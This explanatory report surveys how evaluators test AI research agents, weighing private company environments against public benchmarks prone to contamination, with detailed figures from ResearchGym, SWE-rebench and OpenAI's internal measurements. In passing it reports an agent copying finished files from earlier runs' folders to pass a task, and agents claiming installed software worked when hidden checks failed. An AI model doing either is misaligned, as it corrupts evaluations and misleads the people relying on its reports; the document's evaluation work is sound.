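# Copying real research environments to evaluate AI agents: private access and public contamination

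## What research environments are and why evaluators copy them

A research environment is everything a researcher works with on a project: code, data, computing power, documents, tools, messages from colleagues, and the permissions that determine who can change what. Evaluators copy these environments to test whether AI systems can do research, especially research that produces better AI systems. A copy (or clone) is a reconstruction in which an AI system can repeatedly attempt the same task from the same starting state. Finding an environment to copy is difficult because the most realistic ones belong to companies and are closed to outsiders, while those that anyone may copy are on the public internet, where the system being tested may already have encountered them.

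### Agents and their surroundings

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make it act as an agent, engineers run it in a loop with tools. The model proposes a command, a program runs it, and the model reads the output and proposes the next one. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) uses Wooldridge and Jennings's (1995) definition of an agent as a computer system that acts autonomously in an environment to meet its objectives. On this account, an AI research agent acts by writing and running code. The agent's scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

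A company that trains language models might ask an agent to improve its training pipeline, the chain of programs that cleans the text, trains a model on it across thousands of processors, saves the model at intervals and measures its quality. The goal might be to reach the same quality with a tenth less computing time. The agent needs the pipeline's code and the logs of earlier runs, which show where the time goes. It needs the records of past experiments, because the team has probably tried most of the obvious ideas already. It needs a share of the cluster (the linked machines on which training runs) and permission to use it. It also needs to know things that nobody wrote down, for example that one rack of machines gives erratic timings, or that the team distrusts a certain quality measure and checks another before believing a result.

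Such a job involves more than writing faster code. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the research workflow of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. One category covers running things, which includes monitoring training runs, catching problems as they emerge, restoring failing runs, and keeping large clusters busy and quick to recover. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, divides the work by role instead. The pipeline assignment calls for both roles: research scientists, who form hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas deserve computing time, and research engineers, who write the code, monitor the runs and fix the bugs.

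Real workspaces are also untidy, which affects scores. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) took 75 tasks from researchers' own sessions with agents. It restored each workspace to the moment of a real request without cleaning it, leaving in place outdated drafts, misleading file names and failed attempts. Each task has a checklist, and an agent solves the task only if it passes every item. Three of the seven models solved about 69% of the tasks when the checklist covered only the requested deliverables and general norms. The same work scored between 28.4% and 40.0% once the checklist also included requirements from earlier decisions and workspace files.

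That fall is partly due to the longer checklist, which offers more ways to fail. But the gap between the best and worst of the three models also grew, from 0.44 to 11.56 percentage points, so the extra requirements separated models that had scored almost the same. In one task, which resembles the pipeline example, two repair attempts both got a broken training run going again, but one passed all 20 checks and the other passed 16. The weaker attempt no longer used the same method, because it had changed how the program handled coordinates, labels and losses (the quantities that training tries to reduce), even though a reference paper in the workspace specified how to handle them.

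### Who wants such tests

AI companies have tied some of their safety rules to what models can do in research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' position in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a stricter security standard. A model reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research and development, as shown by either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard.

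Most of this wording concerns a model's effect on real work inside a company, and a score on self-contained coding problems is weak evidence of that effect. The wording may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Anthropic set a similar pair of thresholds in March 2025, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically accelerating progress, then overhauled its policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for risk reports and external review of them.

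OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* extends the idea to the whole industry. It proposes requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Capability would be measured mainly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Predicting text is a different task from improving a pipeline, so if the thresholds are meant to detect automated research, they would depend heavily on those other evaluations.

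Governments also have a stake. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Policymakers may have to decide what developers must report, whether to require a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and where to set regulatory thresholds, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). Toner and colleagues found that, for now, the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. For example, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a milestone in research automation based on OpenAI's own measurements.

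Forecasters want the tests because many expect automated AI research to speed up AI progress sharply. According to Epoch AI, they usually forecast by extending trends in past data. Those data track things that are easy to measure, such as computing power or the length of tasks that a model can complete, for which the evaluation nonprofit METR publishes the best-known series. The tasks behind the trend leave out much of what separates fine-tuning a small model from coordinating five projects at once, over a million lines of code and with no clear criterion of success. Toner and colleagues arrange research skills on a ladder that runs from engineering through conducting experiments and generating ideas to strategy and leadership. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmark for the top two rungs.

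Better tests would not settle every dispute. At the workshop, people who expected runaway progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away results that went against them. When an agent fails, the first group sees a missing piece of software and the second sees a lasting bottleneck. Both groups still agreed that the data were worth gathering.

### Why copy, and what stands in the way

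Copying a live pipeline freezes it at one moment and lets evaluators reset it between tests. The live pipeline itself changes from day to day, so agents tested on different days face different jobs, and an agent that breaks something breaks it for everyone. *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents in industry, describes a general trade-off in which environments closer to the real world contain more randomness and make tests harder to repeat exactly.

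Evaluators invent environments from scratch for small tasks. For the higher rungs of the ladder, Toner and colleagues expect a realistic test to need training code, datasets, records of past experiments and more, and they think cloning a real environment is the most feasible way to get these. A record of years of failed experiments, for example, is hard to make up. But they note that real environments are either proprietary, and so accessible only inside companies, or public, and so at risk of appearing in the training data of the models under test.

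Companies keep their research environments closed partly to protect trade secrets, since the pipeline is a large part of an AI company's advantage over its rivals. When OpenAI decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, it remarked on how competitively sensitive they were, and the code and experiments behind such figures are far more sensitive. Companies also have security reasons, because a working copy of the pipeline may reveal how the systems around it are set up. A model that crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold triggers stricter security. The environments where a test would matter most are therefore likely to be the hardest to access.

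The last reason is personal data. The environment includes colleagues' messages, which they did not write for strangers. Tang and colleagues describe the same obstacle in other industries, where privacy rules keep bank transactions, health records and legal files away from researchers. They also warn that heavily anonymized or synthetic data may lose subtle but critical details. In the pipeline example, an editor who deletes the team's chat history to protect the people in it also deletes the remark about the erratic rack.

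Public environments have none of these problems. *DeltaML-Bench* (2026), a set of 48 tasks built on published research, gives each agent a paper, its code repository, the dataset and the baseline results, along with a command line and a way to query its score. That covers a fair part of what the pipeline agent needs, but not chat history or a log of a team's abandoned runs. The benchmark is also open to everyone, so its contents could end up in training data.

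### How answers leak

*FrontierCS 2* (2026) takes a paper and its released code, deletes the paper's contribution, and uses the deleted code as the human standard for an agent to beat. In a similar task, an evaluator might remove a published speed-up from an open training pipeline and ask an agent to make the pipeline faster. The agent starts with a working repository, which is more realistic than a bare problem statement, but the speed-up is still in the published paper.

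Contamination is any exposure of a model to test tasks or their answers that raises its score without raising its ability. In a training leak, the exposure comes from the model's training data. For example, the data may include the paper that describes a speed-up, so the model recalls the speed-up instead of discovering one. In a run-time leak, the exposure happens during the test, when the agent finds the paper on the web or a forgotten copy of the finished code in the environment. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A speed-up published well after that date is unlikely to have leaked through training, but an agent with a web browser can still look it up.

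A held-out set is a group of test tasks that evaluators keep unpublished. The FrontierCS Team holds back more than 100 tasks besides the 48 it has released. The grader is the program, model or human expert that scores the agent's work. Graders can also leak information, so designers limit what they reveal. The grader in *When AI Designs AI* (2026) returns a single number and never shows the correct labels. The judge in *FrontierCS 2* gives a score on development tests while the agent works, then grades the final submission on tests the agent has not seen. Both measures stop an agent from tailoring its work to the test, but neither removes a published answer from the model's memory.

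Fidelity is how closely a copy reproduces the features of the original that affect how well an agent does. A copy of the pipeline probably loses no fidelity if it omits the office calendar. If it omits the record of failed experiments, an agent may waste days on ideas the team has already ruled out, and its score will be too low. Removing the clutter makes the job easier than the real one, so the score will be too high. Code is easy to reproduce because it can be copied exactly. The knowledge that experienced people have by feel is harder to reproduce, and Tang and colleagues doubt that data can fully capture it.

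### Two weaknesses in the same benchmarks

Chan and colleagues argue that benchmarks for AI research do not fully capture the work, because real research has ambiguous objectives, longer time horizons, coordination across projects and messier feedback. Scores can therefore show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is. They also note that some benchmarks draw on public sources such as GitHub, where programmers share code, Kaggle, which hosts data-science competitions, and published papers. This material could leak into training sets, and the scores would then overstate what the models can do.

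Chan and colleagues say that leaks may raise scores but don't estimate by how much, which would take separate experiments. Leaks and unrealistic tasks can both make an agent look more capable than it is, and fixing one problem tends to worsen the other. Writing small new tasks avoids leaks but moves the test further from real research, while adopting a large public project does the reverse. Chan and colleagues add that results depend on the scaffold and the task setup, which makes scores from different setups hard to compare. They also note that models can quickly become too capable for a test to be useful, which is a reason for caution about paying for an elaborate copy.

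Evaluators have five main ways to handle the dilemma. They can build environments from public papers and code and try to limit leaks. Companies can test agents on their own work in their existing environments. Researchers can give agents questions whose answers nobody has published yet. An organization can copy its private environment and keep the copy private. Or a company can let outside evaluators test agents in its environment without releasing it.

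## Building test environments from public material

Anyone can rerun a test built from public papers and code. A sceptic can read the task, look for mistakes in the grader, and see whether the result holds with another model. Rival companies' models can attempt the same job on the same hardware. None of this requires a company's permission, and people checking the test don't have to trust those who wrote it. Models can learn public material in training or find it online, but evaluators can limit this by choosing papers too recent for the model to have learned, blocking the relevant web pages, writing tasks from scratch, or continually replacing old tasks. If these measures work well enough, using public material has little downside.

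In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built a benchmark from five machine-learning papers published in 2025. They estimate that running all of it costs more than $300 in model fees and about $360 in computing time, so a university group could afford to repeat it. They also published the code and complete records of the agents' runs.

### From a paper to a task

The three researchers started with 1,387 papers that four leading conferences had singled out in 2025. GPT-5 read each paper and recorded, among other things, whether the code was public, how much graphics memory the experiments needed and whether a program could score the results. The researchers used these records to narrow the list to 90 papers, then chose five by hand. They rejected experiments that needed a lot of memory or days of training, and datasets that people had to apply to use. One paper was excluded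 because its results were timings on a particular small computer, which would be meaningless on other hardware.

Each task is a triple (R, T, g) of a starter repository, a task description and a grader. The agent may also have a budget of time and money. In the task made from the SD-LoRA paper, the agent must teach an image classifier new categories, one batch after another, without making it forget the earlier ones. The paper builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a large model by training a small add-on. SD-LoRA splits each adjustment into a direction and a size, then freezes the old directions while continuing to train the sizes. The starter repository contains code for scoring and for older methods, but not for SD-LoRA. The description gives the goal and a table of the older methods' scores, with an empty row for the agent's. The grader runs the paper's original evaluation,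 and the agent can call it as often as it likes.

Removing a paper's method takes more than deleting a file, because parts of it also appear in shared utilities, settings files and option names. SD-LoRA's repository mixes ordinary LoRA code with the paper's refinements. The researchers kept some of the ordinary code because the baselines use it, although they recognized that it might steer an agent toward LoRA. Two of them compared versions of each cleaned repository and settled the doubtful cases. They also tried having language-model agents do the cleaning, but the agents did it poorly. As a final check, the researchers restored the withheld methods and reproduced the papers' scores with small deviations. Without this check, an agent might fail only because the repository was broken, and the researchers might not know.

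On each task, the best older method, or baseline, sets the lower bound, and the withheld method sets a soft upper bound that an agent may beat. To compare tasks, Garikaparthi and colleagues divide the agent's score by the withheld method's score. On the SD-LoRA task, the baseline reaches 86.75% accuracy and the withheld method 88.01%, so an agent that simply reran the baseline would get a ratio of 0.986. A ratio of 0.95 on this task is therefore worse than the baseline, though it sounds close to expert level, so the share of runs that beat the baseline is more informative.

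The protection against training leaks is that all five papers first appeared online after GPT-5's knowledge cutoff of 30 September 2024. The earliest appeared on 21 October 2024, three weeks after the cutoff, and the latest on 9 June 2025.

To keep the agents from finding the answers through web search during a run, the researchers also filtered search results by date and blocked 160 addresses, including preprint pages, mirror sites, conference proceedings and the source papers' own code on GitHub. They give the filter's cutoff as October 2024 in one place and 31 December 2024 in another. If the later date is right, the filter would have let through two of the five source papers, and only the blocklist would have kept the agents from reading the answers in them.

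### What GPT-5 managed

The main agent was GPT-5 in a simple scaffold with a command line, file editing and web search. It tried each task three times, and each run had up to 12 hours on one graphics processor (GPU) and $10 of model fees. The agent beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. A sub-task usually involved trying the same method on another dataset.

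The table gives one measure from each task's main sub-task. Higher is better throughout, and the averages include runs that failed.

| Task and measure | Paper first online | Baseline | Authors' method | GPT-5, best of three | GPT-5, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image categories (accuracy, %) | 22 January 2025 | 86.75 | 88.01 | 80.42 | 30.75 |
| Splitting materials-science text into units (micro-F1, %) | 9 June 2025 | 83.50 | 84.90 | 42.25 | 14.08 |
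| Finding the caption for an image (recall, %) | 21 October 2024 | 60.65 | 63.35 | 58.95 | 37.42 |
| Explaining predictions from time series (measure A) | 5 June 2025 | 0.448 | 0.463 | 0.589 | 0.329 |
| Reusing experience in reinforcement learning (return) | 23 October 2024 | 3,395 | 4,102 | 1,407 | 580 |

The one success came on the time-series task, where the agent found a method different from the published one. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement over the baseline. Their detailed results show a gain of about 31% on one version of the measure and a loss of about 8% on the other, and 11.5% matches the average of the two. The agent beat published experts on the first version, but the 11.5% figure alone makes its improvement look more consistent than it was.

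Public task descriptions also let outsiders check the researchers' conclusions. More than 20 runs on the SD-LoRA task all proposed variations on one method, LoRA plus a penalty for changing what the model had already learned. The researchers treat this as a failure to explore and say the task descriptions leave the approach open. But the description for this task includes a tip to use techniques based on or inspired by LoRA. The tip weakens this example, though it can't be the whole explanation, since agents also repeated themselves on the other tasks.

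Two other agents, Claude Code running Opus 4.5 and Codex running GPT-5.2-Codex, had twice the time and money but only one attempt at each task. They completed 43.2% and 62.6% of the sub-tasks, respectively, and the researchers again saw agents do well occasionally but not reliably. All of these models date from 2025, so the scores are better evidence of how the test works than of what agents can do now.

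One experiment helps show how much a leak would have mattered. The researchers told GPT-5 the core idea of each withheld method in a few sentences and let it try again. No hinted run beat the baseline. On the SD-LoRA task, the agent implemented the idea faithfully and reached 78.52%, slightly below its best result without the hint. On the reinforcement-learning task, its plan used the idea correctly, but the program meant to generate extra training data never produced any. Hinted runs averaged 0.533 of the authors' score, against 0.394 without hints, though with so few runs the difference could be luck.

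A leak of the idea alone would probably have changed GPT-5's headline result very little, because the agent struggled mainly with getting ideas to work. Leaks are therefore less of a concern for the 2025 scores than for later ones. An agent that can build whatever is described to it has much more to gain from remembering the description, so leak controls have to improve as agents do.

Leaks can also come from files left by earlier runs. During early trials, Claude Code couldn't generate some data it needed, so it searched the disk, found folders from five previous runs and copied the finished files into its own workspace. The researchers isolated the workspaces before the final runs and used a second agent to look for cheating in the records. They reviewed its findings by hand and confirmed cheating in every run it had flagged, but they warn that it may have missed other cases.

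### Getting the code to run

ResearchGym installs the software for each task in advance, so that a failure reflects the agent's research rather than a missing library. *ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do this installation themselves. It uses 44 AI research repositories created since January 2024 and gives agents a nearly empty machine with two GPUs and their drivers. The agents must install everything else without changing the repository's code. Increasingly strict hidden checks then test the result.

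Agents passed an easy check, whether the installed software could detect the GPU, on 79.5% to 93.2% of the repositories. But the best agents got the repository's own training or inference program working on one GPU in only 48.8% of the applicable cases, and on several GPUs in 37.5%. The agents used GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.7 and a version of DeepSeek-V3.1, and they stopped after 7 to 13 minutes on average, so a more persistent or newer agent might do considerably better.

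Sapiens, a repository from Meta's research group, depends on a package that can appear to be installed while lacking a compiled component. That component has to match the exact versions of the other software, but this requirement is rarely in the instructions. Two agents each installed more than 11 gigabytes of software and then failed on that component. Agents also tended to report success without trying the program. Sonnet 4.5 reported 20 capabilities as working that failed the hidden checks, while GPT-5.1-Codex reported only 4, largely because it left uncertain answers blank.

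Evaluators who build tests from public research must do this installation work for every repository before they can test an agent. Installing everything in advance also makes the test easier than the original research, because research engineers spend part of their job getting other people's code to run. But if the agent has to do the installation and never gets past it, evaluators learn nothing about its ideas. ResearchGym and ResearchEnvBench are more useful together because they separately test getting code to run and developing ideas, and a real project needs both.

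### Other ways to limit leaks

Blocking a paper's original code is essential when the task is to reproduce that paper. In PaperBench (April 2025), agents have to replicate published AI research, and they could copy most of the solution from a working implementation. A block is simple to explain and easy to apply, but it stops only what the evaluator thought to list, and a model may already have read the same code during training. ResearchGym needed about 32 blocked addresses per paper, which gives some idea of how many copies of a single result are online.

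METR wrote the tasks in RE-Bench (2024) from scratch, so when they were new there was no source paper for a model to remember, and it compared agents with human experts on the same tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues still give RE-Bench only partial credit for avoiding contamination in their comparison of benchmarks, and they give none to MLE-bench, which draws on Kaggle competitions. A task written from scratch may still have a solution that resembles known techniques, and people can discuss the task and post answers once it is public. RE-Bench also needs far more hardware than ResearchGym. The same comparison lists 640 gigabytes of graphics memory for RE-Bench and 12 for ResearchGym. Few outside groups can rerun a test on that scale, so publishing it loses some of its advantage.

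A third approach is to keep collecting new tasks, as *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) does for software engineering. A program searches GitHub for reported problems that a programmer has since fixed and supplied tests for. A language model works out how to install the project. The program then runs the tests on the code before and after the programmer's fix, and keeps the task only if at least one test goes from failing to passing. An agent then gets the old code and the problem report, and has to write its own fix.

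The resulting benchmark had 294 tasks from 169 repositories. The team ran every model five times in the same scaffold, so that differences in scores would come from the models. The benchmark's public leaderboard flags any result that includes tasks older than the model's release. This is stricter than using the knowledge cutoff, because a model's release comes after its cutoff.

Badertdinov and colleagues checked for contamination by comparing models' scores on their tasks from March and April 2025 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a human-reviewed set of similar tasks. Those older tasks were drawn from the original SWE-bench, which had been public since late 2023. A DeepSeek-V3 model released in March 2025 solved 39.7% of the older tasks and 21.3% of the new ones. Qwen2.5-72B's score fell much less, from 11.3% to 9.3%. They concluded that contamination might have inflated some models' scores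 on the older set.

Leaks are only one possible explanation for the lower scores. Nobody had checked the new tasks by hand, and the team acknowledges that some may be badly described or impossible to solve from the report alone, which would lower every model's score. Some models' scores fell more than others', which is stronger evidence of leaks than a uniform fall would be, since models differ in what they trained on. However, harder tasks can also hurt some models more than others. The comparison is a good reason to prefer fresh tasks, but it doesn't measure how much the old ones leaked.

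### How protection by date expires

The paper behind ResearchGym's time-series task went online on 5 June 2025. GPT-5's training cutoff is 30 September 2024, so it could not have learned the method from the paper during training. A later model with a cutoff of 30 September 2025 could have, because the paper had been online for almost four months by then. The benchmark's other four papers had been online at least as long, so the cutoff would no longer protect any of the tasks. Blocking web pages wouldn't help, because the model could have learned the methods during training.

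A model with a training cutoff in mid-2026 could have learned even more. ResearchGym appeared in February 2026, and its appendix describes the withheld method for each task and what previous agents tried. The full records of those attempts are also public. Publishing this material lets outsiders check the benchmark, but it also gives future models more information about it.

Garikaparthi and colleagues chose their papers based on the cutoffs of leading models as of August 2025. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex came out later, so anyone relying on dates for these two models, or for any new model run on the benchmark, has to recheck the papers against that model's cutoff.

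Expiry is especially harmful to forecasts. Newer models usually have later cutoffs, so leaks raise only their scores. If a 2026 model beats GPT-5 on these tasks, some of the difference may come from better research ability and some from training on the papers. Forecasters need a chart of scores over time to estimate how quickly AI research is being automated, but the chart would show both effects as progress and so tend to overstate the pace.

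The SWE-rebench results may show a trace of contamination. The DeepSeek-V3 model from March 2025 replaced one from December 2024. Tasks from January 2025 were new to the older model but already public when the newer one came out, and on those tasks the newer model scored 21.7% against the older model's 19.1%. On tasks from March and April, the newer model lost its advantage, scoring 21.3% against 21.9%. A leak would produce that pattern, but chance could too, because the standard errors range from about 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points.

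### Whether constant renewal solves the problem

Evaluators could keep replacing the tasks. Conferences publish new papers every year and programmers fix new bugs every day, so the supply won't run out. If evaluators always test a model on material from after its training cutoff, it shouldn't matter that last year's tasks have expired.

How well this works depends on how much of the work a program can do. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier pipeline to 20 programming languages. It started with 29.5 million proposed code changes and ended with 32,079 usable tasks, about one for every 920 changes. Its setup agent, given one attempt per repository, succeeded on about a fifth of them. These losses are tolerable because computers do the searching and GitHub is enormous.

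Research tasks take much more work to replace. Garikaparthi and colleagues got five tasks out of 1,387 papers, and people had to clean each repository and confirm that no trace of the method remained. The researchers hope that stronger models will take over the cleaning, since removing a method ought to be easier than inventing one. Until then, a benchmark of this kind can probably gain only a few tasks a year, while new models come out every few months. The filters also select small experiments that fit on one GPU. The training runs that matter most for company safety thresholds are far larger, and replacing old tasks with new ones doesn't bring the benchmark closer to that scale.

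Automation also lowers the quality of the tasks. When the V2 team examined failed attempts on 300 tasks, they found cases where the tests required a particular function name that the description never mentioned, so an agent could fix the problem correctly and still fail. The team attached warning labels to such tasks so that users can filter them out, but a language model assigns the labels and will miss some faults. Human reviewers would catch more of them but slow the renewal down.

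Scores from different batches are also hard to compare. In the original SWE-rebench, Llama-3.3-70B solved 8.2% of the January 2025 tasks and 11.2% of those from March and April, while GPT-4.1's score fell from 31.1% to 26.7%, though neither model had changed. If an evaluator had tested one model on the January tasks and its successor on the later ones, part of the difference between their scores would have come from the tasks.

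Evaluators can deal with this by rerunning the old models on every new batch. For bug-fixing tasks, the main obstacle is cost, as long as the old models remain available. The cost rises quickly for research tasks that take 12 or 24 hours each and need several attempts to average out luck. Keeping a fixed set of tasks in every batch would provide a common reference at lower cost, but later models may have learned those tasks if they are public. Renewal therefore works best for comparing models that are available at the same time, and less well for tracking progress over several years.

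The last difficulty would remain even if renewal were free, because the same kind of pipeline produces both benchmark tasks and a much larger supply of training tasks. SWE-rebench V2 is mainly a source of training material. Its 32,079 tasks come with ready-made environments so that developers can train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and gets a reward when the tests pass. The team released more than 120,000 further tasks, based on programmers' descriptions of their own changes, for the same purpose. The 294 benchmark tasks in the first version were part of a public dataset of more than 21,000 tasks that the team offered for training.

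ResearchGym could serve the same purpose on a smaller scale. Its designers recorded the agents' actions, partly because such records can help train other models, and released all the records. They consider the tasks too hard for training small models directly, but that matters less to a company whose models already succeed some of the time.

An agent may have practised on thousands of similar tasks without seeing the ones in the test. Neither a check of dates nor a search for copied text would detect this. The agent will have learned some real abilities, such as installing unfamiliar projects, reading error messages and finding the faulty line. But it may also have learned habits that suit this type of test, such as using the function names test writers tend to expect, or changing only a few files because the right fix usually does (the median V2 task changes three). These habits would raise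 its score on new tasks of the same type but do little for a researcher whose problem comes with no tests.

The V2 team did not run the training experiments that would show how different selections of its tasks affect what agents learn. An evaluator could check what agents learn by training a model on such tasks and then giving it comparable work in an unfamiliar form, for example with a vague request instead of a problem report and a human expert grading the work instead of tests. If the improvement carried over, the model would have learned something useful. If most of it disappeared, scores on tasks of the familiar kind would be inflated, even on new tasks.

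## Measuring inside the company that owns the environment

An AI company can test agents on its own research without building a copy of its research environment. Its researchers already give agents real jobs in the company's pipeline, with the code, cluster, records of failed experiments and chat history in place. The company can count how often the agents succeed. Nobody has to remove a method from a published repository, and no trade secrets or private messages leave the company.

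Anthropic argues for this kind of evidence in *When AI builds itself*, because public benchmarks reveal a lot about what models can do but not how much they speed up AI development. One of its examples is CORE-Bench, in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, so it can no longer measure improvement. A company's own work doesn't have this limit, because researchers can give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

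Internal figures can also differ greatly from benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work to estimate the length of task that agents can complete 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark and a general index of capability were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures a task by how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a three- or fourfold gap, which may reflect the messiness of real work.

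Some of the evidence exists only inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes teams that held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell at several of these teams' sessions during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel run by people.

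A company can also ask its staff directly about the thresholds in its safety rules. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. The poll was small and measured preference rather than output. But OpenAI's "High" threshold also uses a mid-career engineer as the point of comparison, so the poll question is much closer to the threshold's wording than a score on coding problems is.

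### Turning past work into fixed tests

A company can turn jobs its staff have finished into fixed tests or record how agents do on current jobs, and OpenAI has done both.

OpenAI's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, have included two fixed tests. One uses internal pull requests, which are programmers' proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before accepting. An evaluator can turn an old pull request into a task, much as SWE-rebench does with public code. The other test consists of questions about past research bottlenecks, problems that held up OpenAI's own work.

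In the pipeline example, an agent given a pull-request task might have to make the program skip damaged data files. An agent given a bottleneck question might have to explain why training became a fifth slower after an update. The bottleneck question is closer to research because the agent has to find the cause instead of making a change it was told to make. The company's staff have solved both problems, so the evaluator has a known answer to grade against.

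Fixed tests give every model the same tasks, so a difference in scores can't come from a difference in tasks. Companies also have plenty of internal tasks to draw on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent, while ResearchGym has five tasks. OpenAI was looking for misbehaviour rather than measuring research skill, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI couldn't simply turn all of these tasks into a capability test, because that would also need a reliable grader.

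A test copied from past work can leak its answer during a run, even if the copy never leaves the company. Repositories usually keep a history of changes, and an agent that can read the history from after the original job can find the real fix. Messages in the team's chat may also describe it. The evaluator has to remove everything written after the job began.

A test built from accepted pull requests also leaves out much of the work that researchers were right to abandon, because someone who drops an idea after three weeks may never submit a pull request for it.

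### Private code may not be unseen

Keeping tasks off the internet prevents them from leaking into training only if the model's developer also keeps them out of its training data. A company that tests a model it developed on its own past work has a good reason to train on its code, because a model that knows the company's libraries and conventions would be more useful to its engineers. It could also train on records of employees' sessions with agents, or turn old pull requests into practice tasks, as SWE-rebench V2 did with public code.

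In the data and training section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained Astra on its own repositories, or whether it excluded the ones it uses for tests. The section describes "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information, and explains in general terms how reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason, but it doesn't mention OpenAI's own code.

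OpenAI gives this kind of detail for some other tests. In September it revised the card's alignment section to clarify which evaluations it had constructed after training. One set of tests checks whether users can trick the model into giving harmful help, and half of its prompts came from an attacking model that had generated none of the training data. OpenAI also keeps some text out of training to measure perplexity, though thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company admits the amount is small. Since OpenAI can hold out text and attacking models, it can probably hold out pull requests too, and it could state whether it has done so.

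How much harm such training does depends on what the score is for. Suppose a model has trained on the pipeline's repository, including the fix for last year's slowdown. On a test made from that slowdown, the model may reproduce the fix, and its score would then overstate its ability. Next month's slowdown has no fix to reproduce, but training on the code still helps the model, much as experience helps a long-serving engineer. If OpenAI wants to measure how much the model speeds up OpenAI's research, the score should include that advantage. The same advantage makes the score misleading as a prediction of how the model would do at another company, or as a comparison with a rival's model that has not trained on the code.

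A company could limit the problem by testing only on pull requests written after it finished collecting training data. Like recent papers, these would stop being unseen once the next model trained on newer code. The company could instead permanently exclude whole repositories from training. That would make the model less useful to the people who work in those repositories, and it might not be enough, since engineers copy code between projects.

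### How OpenAI scores live work

Current jobs mostly avoid this problem because nobody has finished them when the model is trained. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts records of work, to study whether coding agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably take and counted only those whose outcomes it could determine. It left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

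"Researcher" meant anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The agent-use data covered most but not all of the organization's coding-agent use.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report followed in November 2026. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam notes that OpenAI had updated its methodology by then, so the September description may not exactly match how it produced these figures.

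The results varied widely by type of work. The table combines rates from OpenAI's summary with two from a Russian news article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Inference means running a trained model to produce answers.

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
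| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

Success rates varied by a similar amount across broader categories. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. If monitoring jobs are usually shorter than coding jobs, some of the spread reflects the length of the work rather than its type.

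The 29% rate matters to anyone who hopes agents will soon build the tests themselves. ResearchGym reports that agents were poor at cleaning repositories in its own trials. OpenAI's agents have its internal tools and still fail at most of their environment-building tasks, although a failed attempt may save a person some time.

Dropping uncertain cases could push the headline figures up or down. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 40 clearly succeed, 45 clearly fail and 15 have no clear outcome. The published success rate would be 40 out of 85, or 47%. The true rate could be anywhere from 40%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 55%, if they all succeeded. Researchers may abandon an agent's bad work or use its good work without saying so, and a record of the session might look the same in both cases.

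TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The classifier might count such work as a success unless it has access to what happened afterwards.

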